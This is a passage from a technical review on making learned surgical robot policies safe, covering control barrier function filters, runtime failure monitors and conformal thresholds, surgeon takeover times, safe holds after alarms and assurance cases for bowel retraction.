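With $\gamma = 20$, the tool would settle only 0.25 mm inside the vessel, and in normal use it could work within 0.5 mm of the vessel instead of 2 mm. But a larger $\gamma$ makes the filter less tolerant of delay. If the filter receives the distance $t_d$ seconds late, a tool that approaches as fast as permitted can stop short of the vessel only if $\gamma\,t_d \le 1/e$, or about 0.37. The delay can therefore be at most 74 milliseconds with $\gamma = 5$, and 18 with $\gamma = 20$. With the humanoid robot's delay of 156 milliseconds and $\gamma = 5$, a tool that started at rest 10 mm away would overshoot to 2.8 mm inside the vessel, even if the disturbance stayed at the 10 mm a second that the filter allows for.

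### Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, step by step

In *SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy), Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for learned surgical policies and tested it on a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK).

Their filter needs the functions $f$ and $g$, so the team first trains a small neural network to supply them. The network learns to predict how fast the tool moves and turns in response to a command, using 100 demonstrations per task, each 100 steps long. The team calls this model a neural ordinary differential equation because the network's output is a rate of change, which a solver adds up over time. The model covers only the position and orientation of the tool and doesn't include tissue.

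The second step is to measure the model's error. The error $E_{\dot{s}}$ is the largest gap observed between the predicted and actual rate of change, and serves the same purpose as $D$ in the worked example. The error $E_s$ is the largest gap between the predicted and actual next state. The filter uses $E_s$ to draw a small box $Y(s)$ around the present state $s$, and the barrier condition must hold everywhere in the box.

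The model is likely to be worst far from its training data, so a "behavioural" constraint keeps the robot near states from the demonstrations. Its barrier function is

$$b_{\mathcal{T}}(s) = d^2 - \|s - s_{\min}\|^2$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the nearest demonstrated state and $d$ here is the permitted distance from it. The team set $d$ to 0.5 without giving a unit. If that means half a metre, it is longer than the 0.35 m straight path in one of their own tests, and the constraint may hardly ever have acted.

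A "spatial" constraint then describes the no-go zone. For a sphere with centre $x_c$ and radius $r$ it is

$$b(x) = \|x - x_c\|^2 - r^2$$

Close to the surface, this gives nearly the same speed limit as plain distance does. A cylinder needs two functions, one for its side and one for its ends, and the tool is safe if either is positive.

Finally, the quadratic program looks for the action $a$ closest to the policy's own choice $a_{\text{des}}$ that satisfies

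$$\min_{y \in Y(s)} \Big[\nabla b(y)\cdot\big(f(y) + g(y)a\big) - |\nabla b(y)|\,E_{\dot{s}} + \gamma\,b(y)\Big] \ge 0$$

and the same condition for $b_{\mathcal{T}}$. According to the team's timings, the filter adds between one and four milliseconds.

### Collisions avoided and tasks completed

Hu and colleagues applied the filter to three controllers: a policy trained by reinforcement learning with help from demonstrations, a diffusion policy trained by imitation, and a conventional path follower. In a simulator, each controller had to reach for a needle, pick one up, retrieve gauze and transfer a block, with either a spherical or a cylindrical zone in the way. They ran every combination 60 times, 20 with each of three random seeds. The results below are averages over the eight pairings of task and zone.

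| Controller | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Highest filtered rate on any pairing | Success without collision, unfiltered | Success without collision, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Diffusion policy | 87% | 7% | 18% | 10% | 41% |
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 68% |

The filter works in this simulator. When it was used with reinforcement learning, no collisions occurred in 480 runs, which puts the collision rate below about 0.6 per cent for similar zones and tasks.

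The diffusion policy is more relevant to surgery, where most policies learn by imitation, but its results are much weaker. In the needle pick-up task, it collided in only 5 per cent of runs with the cylinder and 2 per cent of runs with the sphere, but it picked up the needle safely in just 12 per cent of runs with either shape. In more than 80 per cent of runs, it avoided the zone but failed the task. One likely reason is that the filter pushes the tool off the demonstrated path, and the demonstrations don't show how to return to it. The reinforcement-learning policy was trained by trial and error, which may have exposed it to more positions off its usual path.

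The published table makes this loss hard to see. Its column for total success, with or without a collision, lists 99 per cent for the filtered diffusion policy on the needle task, but safe successes and collisions together account for at most 17 per cent of those runs. In three rows, success without a collision exceeds total success. For example, the path follower picking up a needle near a cylinder has 88 per cent success without a collision but 78 per cent total success. The two columns cannot describe the same runs, and in every filtered row the total is the same as the unfiltered controller's.

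On the real dVRK, the team compared the reinforcement-learning policy with and without the filter in ten trials. The policy had no information about the zone, which lay on its shortest path to the target. It entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it, though no intrusions in ten trials is compatible with a true intrusion rate of up to 26 per cent. The zones were also large, a sphere 80 mm across and a cylinder 68 mm across, whereas the hard part of surgery is often working within a few millimetres of a vessel. At that scale, the cable errors of one dVRK, 3 mm on average and 6 mm at worst, would matter a great deal.

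The zones were stationary and their locations were known, and the filter kept only the tool's tip out of them. Hu and colleagues leave detecting zones in camera images to future work.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Hu and colleagues state a theorem that a robot starting in a safe state stays safe under their filter. The algebra is sound if the model's real error never exceeds the measured bounds. They justify this assumption with the behavioural constraint, reasoning that the error stays within its bounds as long as the robot stays near demonstrated states.

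A network can be wrong between two states on which it is right, and the largest error in past runs is not a limit on future errors. If 60 runs supplied the maximum and another 60 follow under the same conditions, there is an even chance that the new runs include a larger error. In a patient, tissue pushing on the tool would also change the conditions.

In the team's measurements of the diffusion policy transferring a block near a sphere, the largest error in the rate of change was about 0.006 without the filter and 0.066 with it, in the paper's mixed units of position and angle. The error grew because the filter steered the tool around the zone and into places where the model was less accurate. A developer who measured only unfiltered runs would have set the error bound about eleven times too low.

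The proof also assumes continuous time, but the recorded steps are a tenth of a second apart. If the filter acts at the same interval, a tool moving at its full permitted speed covers a fraction $0.1\gamma$ of the remaining distance before the next correction. Above $\gamma = 10$, it could cross the boundary in a single step. When Hu and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 5 to 25, the average margin fell from 99 to 48 mm. They warn that a large $\gamma$ leaves too little room to compensate for delay and model error.

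The filter is still useful because it turns an open question about a neural network into a narrower one about the size of an error, which a perturbation rig can measure. But the guarantee is conditional, and a hospital would need evidence that the condition holds.

### Filtering the velocity without a model of the robot

The suturing system of Empleo and colleagues applies its filter to the tool's velocity and relies on an ordinary low-level controller to produce that velocity. The filter therefore needs no learned model and no equations for cables, friction or inertia, which is why the designers call the barrier model-free.

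What they need instead is a low-level controller that is fast enough. Suppose the tool's velocity differs from the filtered command by $e_0$ at first, and this difference dies away at a rate $\lambda$. In one dimension, the tool stays out of the zone if

$$\lambda > \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad h(0) \ge \frac{|e_0|}{\lambda - \gamma}$$

With $\lambda = 20$ and $\gamma = 5$ per second, a tool approaching 15 mm/s faster than commanded must be at least 1 mm away when the filter takes over.

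Empleo and colleagues use the barrier to keep the needle in a region instead of out of one. Once the needle has entered the tissue, a violent pull could tear the wound. They therefore place an ellipsoid between the entry and exit points of the stitch, with half-axes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and define

$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{p_x}{a}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{p_y}{b}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{p_z}{c}\right)^2$$

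where $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the distances from its centre along the three axes. With a single zone the quadratic program has a ready-made solution:

$$\dot{x}_s = \dot{x}_n + \max\big(-n\cdot\dot{x}_n - \gamma h,\; 0\big)\,n$$

Here $\dot{x}_n$ is the velocity the policy commands, $\dot{x}_s$ is the safe velocity, and $n$ is a unit vector that points back into the ellipsoid. If the policy commands an outward velocity of 10 mm/s where the limit is 4 mm/s, the filter adds 6 mm/s inwards.

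The team checked this only offline. They recorded a needle path in the simulator, fed it to the filter as a reference, and found that the filtered path stayed inside the ellipsoid. The simulator could run the velocity loop at most once a second, but a real dVRK accepts at least 100 commands a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle on real hardware. The larger gap is that the policy never had to continue from a position the filter had moved it to. The diffusion policy in Hu and colleagues' tests often failed in that situation.

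Empleo and colleagues acknowledge that cable slack is a further difficulty. It does the most harm when the filter intervenes, because a command to back away from a boundary reverses the motion.

Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, applied the same kind of barrier to cutting around early tumours in the digestive tract. The team enclosed each tumour in a sphere that the tool must not enter. In three simulated scenarios they deliberately placed some of the cutting path's marks inside a sphere, and the filter steered the tool around it each time. They assumed that the tumours' positions and sizes were known, and did not simulate the force between tool and tissue.

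Their guarantee under disturbance is called input-to-state safety, a counterpart of input-to-state stability. It means that the tool will stay within a set somewhat larger than the safe one, which grows with the disturbance. In the worked example without the allowance $D$, a steady push of 10 mm a second would leave the tool 2 mm inside the vessel, and the system would still be input-to-state safe. To protect the vessel, the designer has to calculate this intrusion and move the boundary outwards by at least as much, which again requires an estimate of the largest disturbance.

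### When the forbidden region moves

A vessel that moves towards the tool at speed $v$ reduces the distance just as an approaching tool does. If a sensor can track the vessel, the filter can require

$$u \ge -\gamma h + v + D$$

where $D$ now has to cover only the error in $v$ and the other disturbances. Without tracking, a filter with $\gamma = 5$ would have to stop the tool 1 mm from a liver vessel that can move at 5 mm a second, and 20 mm from a heart surface that can move at 100. Tracking that captured 90 per cent of the heart's speed would reduce the 20 mm to 2 mm. Any error in the estimated position of the vessel comes on top. The estimates of Cordón-Avila and colleagues on a breathing liver phantom would add up to about 3 mm on average.

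Marinho and colleagues include the speed of tracked objects in this way, and they protect the instrument shafts as well as the tips. In operations through the nose, surgeons work with instruments 100 to 300 mm long in a space 20 to 30 mm wide. They see little except the tips, so the shafts can collide with each other or with tissue out of view. Their method calculates the distances between points, lines and planes on the robots and in their surroundings, and separately limits how fast each distance can shrink. It kept two real robot arms from colliding with each other or with a printed model of a head, and it worked while a person steered the robot to cut a membrane. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) extends the barrier condition to boundaries that change with time and to robots with some unknown properties, but it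 assumes a known bound on the disturbance.

Tissue also moves when the tool pushes it. *Localising under the drape* reports an experiment in which researchers drilled into a live pig's spine using a system that corrected only for breathing. The drill pushed the vertebra out of place, which the team had not foreseen. A fixed no-go zone around the spinal cord would have been off by the same distance.

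One answer is to look again before each movement. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, had a robot cut tumours out of hydrogel kidneys modelled on patient scans. A depth camera sees only the surface, and the tissue being removed with the tumour soon hides it. The team therefore simulated thousands of cut and stretched versions of each patient's kidney and trained a network to infer the hidden anatomy from the visible surface. The network located the centre of the tumour with an average error of 2.1 mm, compared with 6.3 mm for a baseline that treated the tumour as rigidly attached to the gripper.

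The robot used this estimate to replan each cut, aiming to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. It removed all eight tumours in 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. When it looked only once, at the start, and relied on the rigid assumption, it failed on all four kidneys, puncturing three tumours and coming so close to the fourth that the team stopped the run. Even with repeated views, the closest cut came within 2.2 mm of the tumour on average.

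Kilmer and colleagues build the boundary into each cutting plan instead of using a barrier function, and a person must approve the plan before the arm moves. They chose this design over a policy such as SRT-H, which relies on noticing and correcting its mistakes, because a cut into a tumour cannot be undone and may go unnoticed until the pathologist's report. A speed limit of 2 mm a second gives the supervisor about three seconds to intervene while the tool crosses the 6 mm margin, or just under two if the tumour is 2.1 mm nearer than the network estimated. The hydrogel did not simulate breathing or bleeding, and because the system updates its model of the anatomy only between cuts, it would not detect movement during one.

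Other systems build the zone directly from live images. In *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback*, a system for chest surgery, each point that the camera measures on a forbidden surface produces a force against the operator's hand. This force can warn a surgeon, but a policy cannot feel it, so the policy's commands need a hard limit. Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, turn live point clouds into a barrier function for walking robots avoiding moving obstacles. One filter plans a safe path ahead and a second corrects the velocity at each moment. Their guarantee assumes that the robot follows velocity commands accurately, which is doubtful for a cable-driven instrument. A camera that measures surfaces also cannot detect a vessel under a layer of fat without something like Kilmer and colleagues' network.

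### Limiting force where contact is necessary

A surgeon cannot operate without touching tissue, so a distance limit suits only structures that the tool must never touch. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) notes that a ban on all contact can sharply reduce what a robot is able to do, and proposes a barrier on force instead. In simplified form it is

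$$h = F_{\max} - F$$

where $F$ is the contact force and $F_{\max}$ the largest acceptable one. The force comes from a model of the contact as a spring and a damper.

*Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) converts the force limit into a position limit. If the surface resists with a known force $\psi(n)$ at an indentation $n$, the tool may go no deeper than

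$$n_{\max} = \psi^{-1}(F_{\max})$$

If tissue behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, a force limit of 1 newton allows 2 mm of indentation. An indentation limit would suit a learned positional controller because the filter would only have to restrict positions. But on tissue three times as stiff, the same 2 mm produces 3 newtons. The two silicone samples that Abdelaal and colleagues used differed in stiffness by almost that much but looked identical, so a camera could not have supplied the right limit. A force sensor at the instrument could supply it if its readings arrive quickly enough.

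### When the filter blocks the operation

A filter can also keep the patient safe but stop the policy from completing the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. "Do not spill" is hard to express as a distance, so the filter learns from camera images which situations lead to a spill. One version prevented spills but also stopped the policy from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this partly to the filter's training data, which came from cautious movements and included few of the states that the bolder policy reached. A surgical filter for "do not tear" would probably have the same problem.

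Geometric filters can also leave the tool stuck. Suppose a vessel lies exactly between the tool and a needle, and the policy commands a straight line. The filter removes the motion towards the vessel, no sideways motion remains, and the tool stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) examines this problem for a round obstacle and a simple linear controller. Some such stopping point is unavoidable. At best it is unstable, so a slight sideways nudge frees the robot. In the paper's example, the stopping point at first attracted the robot from a range of starting positions, but after the researchers trained the controller together with its filter, every run reached the goal.

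*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) attributes long detours and deadlocks to filters that check one action at a time. Its method applies the safety limits while a vision-language-action model generates a sequence of movements, so the robot can begin to turn before it reaches an obstacle. This method seems to suit policies that already predict actions in chunks, although a longer sequence also gives the tissue more time to move.

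Planning ahead does not help if there is too little room. With a vessel on either side of the tool, at distances $h_1$ and $h_2$, the filter has to satisfy

$$-\gamma h_1 + D \;\le\; u \;\le\; \gamma h_2 - D$$

which is possible only if $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2D/\gamma$. With the values of the worked example, the gap has to be at least 4 mm wide, not counting the width of the tool. In a narrower gap no command meets both limits, and the quadratic program has no solution. The designers can accept a smaller $D$ and the risk that comes with it, hold the tissue still so that a smaller $D$ is true, or leave that part of the operation to the surgeon.

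## Detecting unfamiliar situations and returning control to the surgeon

A safety filter keeps the tool out of a forbidden region, but a policy can also fail outside that region. It may close the gripper on nothing, or go on sewing after the needle has dropped. A runtime monitor checks for such failures by calculating a score at each step that should rise when the situation is unlike the training data (out of distribution). If the score passes a threshold, the monitor stops the policy and calls the surgeon.

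### Disagreement among networks

One way to get a score is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. In the earlier example, where every demonstration kept the tool exactly on target, the data did not determine the feedback gain $k$. One network might learn $k = +0.1$ and another $k = -0.3$. Both command no movement when the tool is on target, but when it is 5 mm off, the first commands 0.5 mm outward and the second 1.5 mm inward. This disagreement suggests that the data did not cover the situation.

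If $N$ networks propose the movements $\hat{p}_i$, with mean $\hat{p}$, the usual score is their variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat{p}_i - \hat{p}\|^2$$

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used this score to decide when to hand over control on a real dVRK. Their five networks learned in simulation to pull a piece of tissue into a desired shape. The variance hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Its change over the first step was a much better indicator, because the variance tended to fall further in successful runs. The team therefore set the alarm to go off if the variance did not fall far enough, and a person then finished the task by teleoperation.

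In 40 runs on chicken and beef, the monitor flagged 19 of the 21 runs that needed help and raised four false alarms in the other 19. The success rate rose from 47.5 to 95 per cent, but a person finished 23 of the 38 successful runs. The robot completed 15 by itself, four fewer than it would have without the monitor. Four false alarms are acceptable in exchange for catching 19 failures, but the monitor did not improve the policy itself. The threshold also did not transfer to a two-arm task, where the monitor raised an alarm in seven of ten runs and only one needed help.

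### The suturing ensemble

Empleo and colleagues built an ensemble of diffusion policies for inserting a needle. They trained each network on the same set of about 100 simulated demonstrations, which a scripted expert produced using the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. Their score is the largest entry, ignoring signs, in the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{a,t}$ of the predicted actions:

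$$\hat{\sigma}_t = \max|\Sigma_{a,t}|$$

To set the threshold, they ran the policy in familiar scenes and fitted a normal distribution to the scores. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well that distribution explains a new score $x$ with how well the best-fitting alternative does:

$$\lambda = \frac{L(\hat\theta_0 \mid x)}{L(\hat\theta \mid x)}$$

A small ratio triggers the alarm. The team chose a significance level of 0.05, so a familiar score should trigger it 5 per cent of the time if the normal distribution fits well. That rate applies to each test, so with 20 independent tests in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. Successive scores tend to be similar, which lowers the figure, but the method sets no limit on false alarms per run.

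The team tried three disturbances in the simulator. In the illustrated run where the needle was dropped, it fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30. They suggest the delay arose because the gripper or the phantom mostly hid the needle, so the picture barely changed. Moving the camera to a poor viewing angle kept the alarm active for much of the run. Moving the phantom before insertion often raised no alarm, because the new picture resembled one of the starting positions in the training data. The policy could often cope with that move, so an alarm was usually unnecessary. When the phantom moved after insertion, the score rose sharply.

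These tests do not give a detection rate. For each disturbance, the team combined between 8 and 27 runs and applied the test to the highest score among them at each step, which makes an alarm more likely than in a single run. The team also let the policy continue after every alarm, so the tests showed detection but did not include a handover to the surgeon.

Stopping would have mattered, because the robot carries out the average of the networks' actions, and diffusion policies are meant to avoid averaging.

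### Distance from familiar data

Another kind of monitor ignores the policy's output and measures how far the present observation lies from the training data. A simple version groups the training images into clusters and takes the distance to the nearest cluster centre:

$$s(o) = \min_j \|\phi(o) - c_j\|$$

Here $\phi(o)$ is a compressed description of the observation $o$, and $c_j$ are the centres. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with several learned ones on household tasks such as folding a towel. The best score, logpZO, uses a network that turns familiar observations into standard random noise. It maps an unfamiliar observation to a value $z$ far from the centre of that noise, and the score is $\|z\|^2$.

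A single image can look normal even when the robot is failing. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, therefore judge whether the latest image is a plausible result of the robot's recent commands. Their network learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show after four more actions, given the four images before them. Run in reverse, it converts the image that actually arrived into a noise value $\hat\epsilon$, and the score is

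$$r_t = \left\|\frac{\hat\epsilon_t}{\sigma}\right\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. In one dimension, suppose the needle should follow the gripper by 2 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If the needle stays where it was, it is four standard deviations from the expected place and the score is 16.

### Divergence between two predicted paths

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, get a score from a single network. Their policy, the VLA π0.5, turns random noise into a chunk of future actions. They run it twice from almost the same noise and measure how far apart the two results are at each step $i$:

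$$\delta_i = \|A_i^{(1)} - A_i^{(2)}\|$$

The robot follows the first path until $\delta_i$ exceeds a fixed limit or jumps too sharply from one step to the next. It then takes new images and plans again. The method does not call a surgeon, though a designer could use $\delta_i$ to trigger that call.

The team tested it on a two-armed robot with da Vinci instruments and a soft phantom, with 20 runs per task. The success rate rose from 55 to 60 per cent in passing a needle between the arms, and from 55 to 80 per cent in lifting and cutting off a piece of artificial tissue. These gains amount to one run and five runs respectively, and two equally good methods would differ by as much as the larger gain about one time in six.

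Much of the adaptive method's benefit may come from replanning more often, which a developer could also achieve with a shorter fixed chunk. In a separate comparison with ten runs per setting, tissue cutting succeeded in 40 per cent of runs with the longest fixed chunk, 60 per cent with the best fixed length and 70 per cent with the adaptive method.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Every score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from successful runs alone, without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. The developer records $N$ successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from low to high. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak in position

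$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives position 19, the highest peak of all. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new one does, and so raises a false alarm, is one in 20.

Unlike the test in the suturing study, this guarantee covers a whole run, but it is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. A monitor calibrated on a single set of 19 runs has about a 14 per cent chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 successful runs. False alarms also accumulate over an operation. If each of the 17 steps in the SRT-H gallbladder task had its own 5 per cent monitor, and the alarms were independent, 58 per cent of operations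 that went well would include at least one false alarm.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover the detection of failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the same false-alarm limit and detect almost nothing. Developers can measure the detection rate only on failures they have seen or staged.

Nor does it hold if conditions change. Xu and colleagues used a threshold that varies over the course of a run,

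$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean score at time $t$ in successful runs and $h_t$ the width of the allowance above it. On real robots, they calibrated it with familiar towels and then changed the towel or crumpled it. With several of the scores, the monitor then flagged most runs, including successful ones. A surgical monitor calibrated on a phantom could do the same in its first patient. Recalibrating would require successful runs in patients, which is what the monitor is supposed to make safe.

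### Confident errors

Huang and colleagues compared these approaches using ACT networks as the policies on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real dVRK with synthetic tissue. The test set had 80 successful runs and 320 failed runs of 20 kinds. The table gives results for the camera near the instrument tip, except for the two scores based only on actions.

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms | Slipping needle | Frozen camera |
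|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image compared with expected result of commands | 95.6% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| The same, without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| logpZO, distance from training data | 61.9% | 2.5% | 4 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Spread of one policy's sampled actions | 29.4% | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
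| General vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The frozen camera shows why disagreement between the networks can miss a failure. The last image before the freeze is ordinary, so all the networks respond to it as they did in training and agree. A score calculated only from their actions is then the same as in a successful run, wherever the tool has gone. The best monitor in the table also uses the commands, so it can detect that the image should have changed but did not. A simple check for repeated frames would also catch this fault.

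Networks can also agree because they share a mistake. If every network in the worked example learned $k = +0.1$, the variance 5 mm off target would be zero even though all of them would move the tool outward. Networks trained on the same recordings may well share such errors, because their data has the same gaps and misleading cues. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic failures, in which a policy's plans keep changing, from failures in which its output stays constant while the robot stalls or drifts. Checking for inconsistency detects only the erratic failures. No threshold can fix this, because one low enough to catch a confident error would also flag every familiar state with the same score.

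Monitors that compare images with expectations also miss some problems. For example, they cannot detect a difference in tissue stiffness until the tissue deforms.

The 95.6 per cent figure also does not transfer easily to keyhole surgery, where a camera near the instrument tip is often impractical. With a fixed camera, the same method detected only 46.2 per cent of failures, or 64.1 per cent when combined with logpZO. Even with the camera near the tip, it detected 87.8 per cent of failures that arose naturally, compared with 98.7 per cent of those the team induced, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding blood to the image.

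### From the alarm to the surgeon's hands

Huang and colleagues' monitor raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. For the two tasks on the real robot, the average works out at about 0.86 seconds. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for lost tissue to 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera. The policy is still in control during the delay. Over the overall average delay, a tool moving at 10 mm a second travels about a centimetre, and one limited to 2 mm a second travels about 2 mm.

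The closest measurement of how quickly a surgeon could then react comes from *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Nagy, Drexler and colleagues, 2020), which used a da Vinci console as a driving simulator. Seven people typed text messages with their heads outside the display until an alarm sounded. Their average times to the first steering or braking movement ranged from about 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, and the slowest single response took more than 5 seconds.

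Driving research has far more data on takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no other task had their hands on the wheel in about 1.3 seconds, while those doing something else took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. A surgeon who is watching the display with both hands on the controls might be even faster, but would also have to work out what the instruments are holding.

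Regaining control takes longer than making a first movement. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds and a further 3.89 seconds for drivers to regain control of the car. If a surgeon took as long, about 8 seconds would pass between the failure and full manual control, including the time to detect the failure.

Tissue keeps moving throughout. If it travels a distance $A$ and back $f$ times a second along a sine wave, the furthest it can be from its starting point after a time $T$ of up to half a cycle is

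$$A \sin(\pi f T)$$

A liver that moves 7.7 mm at 12 breaths a minute can shift 4.5 mm in 1 second, about when the alarm sounds. After 2.5 seconds it can have moved the full 7.7 mm, and an average driver would not yet have reacted. The surface of the heart can move its full 8.4 mm in half a beat, long before anyone could respond.

The surgeon cannot be the safeguard for the first few seconds after an alarm, so the robot needs a safe way to wait. In the study by Nagy and colleagues, the car switched to manual control as soon as the alarm sounded, and it was already drifting out of its lane by the time people looked into the display. A surgical robot should keep holding its instruments until the surgeon has actively taken over.

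Earlier warning would help, but designers cannot rely on it. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane. Some people also miss the warning entirely. At each request in *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, two or three participants failed to react. Most participants believed they were handling the takeovers themselves when in fact the automation had stepped in. A surgical display should therefore make it obvious whether the surgeon or the robot is in control.

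Practice may help surgeons take over faster. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a team that rehearsed the emergency switch from robotic to open surgery 20 times and cut the time it took by 55.2 per cent. That switch involves the whole operating team, so the figure does not predict how quickly one surgeon can take the controls, but rehearsing handovers from a policy to a surgeon seems just as worthwhile.

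### Why freezing can injure

Stopping every motor is sensible when the tool is in free space, but if the gripper is holding the liver, it pins one point of an organ that keeps moving as the patient breathes. Suppose the robot freezes at one end of a breath and the tissue behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre. By the other end of the breath, the tissue has stretched by 7.7 mm and pulls with a force of about 3.9 newtons, more than 25 times the average force that the human operator used in Abdelaal and colleagues' silicone experiment. The pull repeats with every breath until someone opens the gripper. If the robot freezes with a needle halfway through a vessel wall, the same movement could lengthen the hole.

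A hold that yields is gentler. If the tool behaves like a spring of stiffness $k_r$ and the tissue has stiffness $k_t$, the largest force is

$$F = A\,\frac{k_t\,k_r}{k_t + k_r}$$

With $k_r = 0.1$ newtons per millimetre, the force drops to about 0.6 newtons, because the tool moves 6.4 mm with the tissue and the tissue stretches by only 1.3 mm. The controller must also switch off any disturbance observer, because it would resist the pull.

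Yielding is the wrong choice for open scissors beside an artery, since the tissue could push the blades into the artery. Opening the jaws relieves the pull on the liver, but would be disastrous if they were clamping a bleeding vessel. Using a camera to follow the tissue avoids both problems unless the camera caused the alarm. An anaesthetist can pause the ventilator to stop the breathing motion for a while, but another person has to react first, and the heartbeat still moves the tissue.

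The right hold therefore depends on what the instrument is doing when the alarm sounds. A learned network that recognises the stage of the operation is a poor basis for choosing the hold, because the scene may be unfamiliar to that network too. In the rabbit appendix trial, for example, the view through a different endoscope was unfamiliar to the network. Jaw position and measured force are better guides. The surgeon could also approve a hold for each stage before handing control to the policy.

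### False alarms and missed failures

Lowering the threshold catches more failures and interrupts more good runs. Thompson and colleagues express the balance as a cost to minimise:

$$FN + P(\text{failure} \mid FP)\cdot FP$$

Here $FN$ is the number of missed failures, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $P(\text{failure} \mid FP)$ the chance that a false alarm causes a failure elsewhere, for instance by distracting a surgeon supervising another robot. In the 40 runs, a threshold on position alone missed two failures and raised four false alarms. Adding a threshold on rotation reduced the misses to one but increased the false alarms to nine. On these numbers, the stricter monitor is better unless a false alarm has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a failure. The difference in misses is a single run, so 20 per cent is only a rough guide. In surgery, the chance should also include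 injuries to the patient on the table, since every false alarm makes the robot hold still mid-task.

The proportion of alarms that are genuine depends on the policy's failure rate as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor detects 95.6 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. If the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, the monitor catches about 48 failures and raises 24 false alarms, so about two in three alarms are genuine. If a better policy fails only once in 1,000 runs, there are about 25 false alarms for each genuine one. Surgeons might then start to dismiss alarms, and real failures would be more likely to surprise them because they are rare. A better policy therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate, and demonstrating that rate takes many more successful runs than the 19 that Huang and colleagues used.

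## What evidence would justify use on patients

Because no single test can establish that a learned policy is safe enough for a patient, an assurance case combines the results from rigs, safety filters and monitors in one structured argument. It begins with a claim about a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can settle, and lists the assumptions behind each. The nuclear and railway industries have long used such arguments, and the FDA has recommended them for infusion pumps since 2014. Writing one makes it easy to spot claims that have no evidence.

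### A case for bowel retraction

Bowel retraction is a good candidate for a first case. Mazza and colleagues have already taken a policy for it from a phantom to pig bowel and live pigs. A human assistant does the job today, so the robot can be compared with one.

*The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons control robotic operations, lists what developers should declare for every automated function. The list includes where and under what conditions the function works, how it can fail, how it hands over control, and who is accountable for supervising it. For bowel retraction, the top-level claim might be:

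> In adults having planned keyhole surgery on the small bowel, the robot grasps healthy bowel where the surgeon points, pulls it straight and keeps it taut. A named surgeon watches throughout and can take over at any moment. The robot causes a serious bowel injury in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations.

The figure is only an illustration. The words "planned" and "healthy" exclude many of the hard cases. Inflamed or blocked bowel tears more easily, and scar tissue from an earlier operation can tether a loop of bowel so that even a gentle pull injures it.

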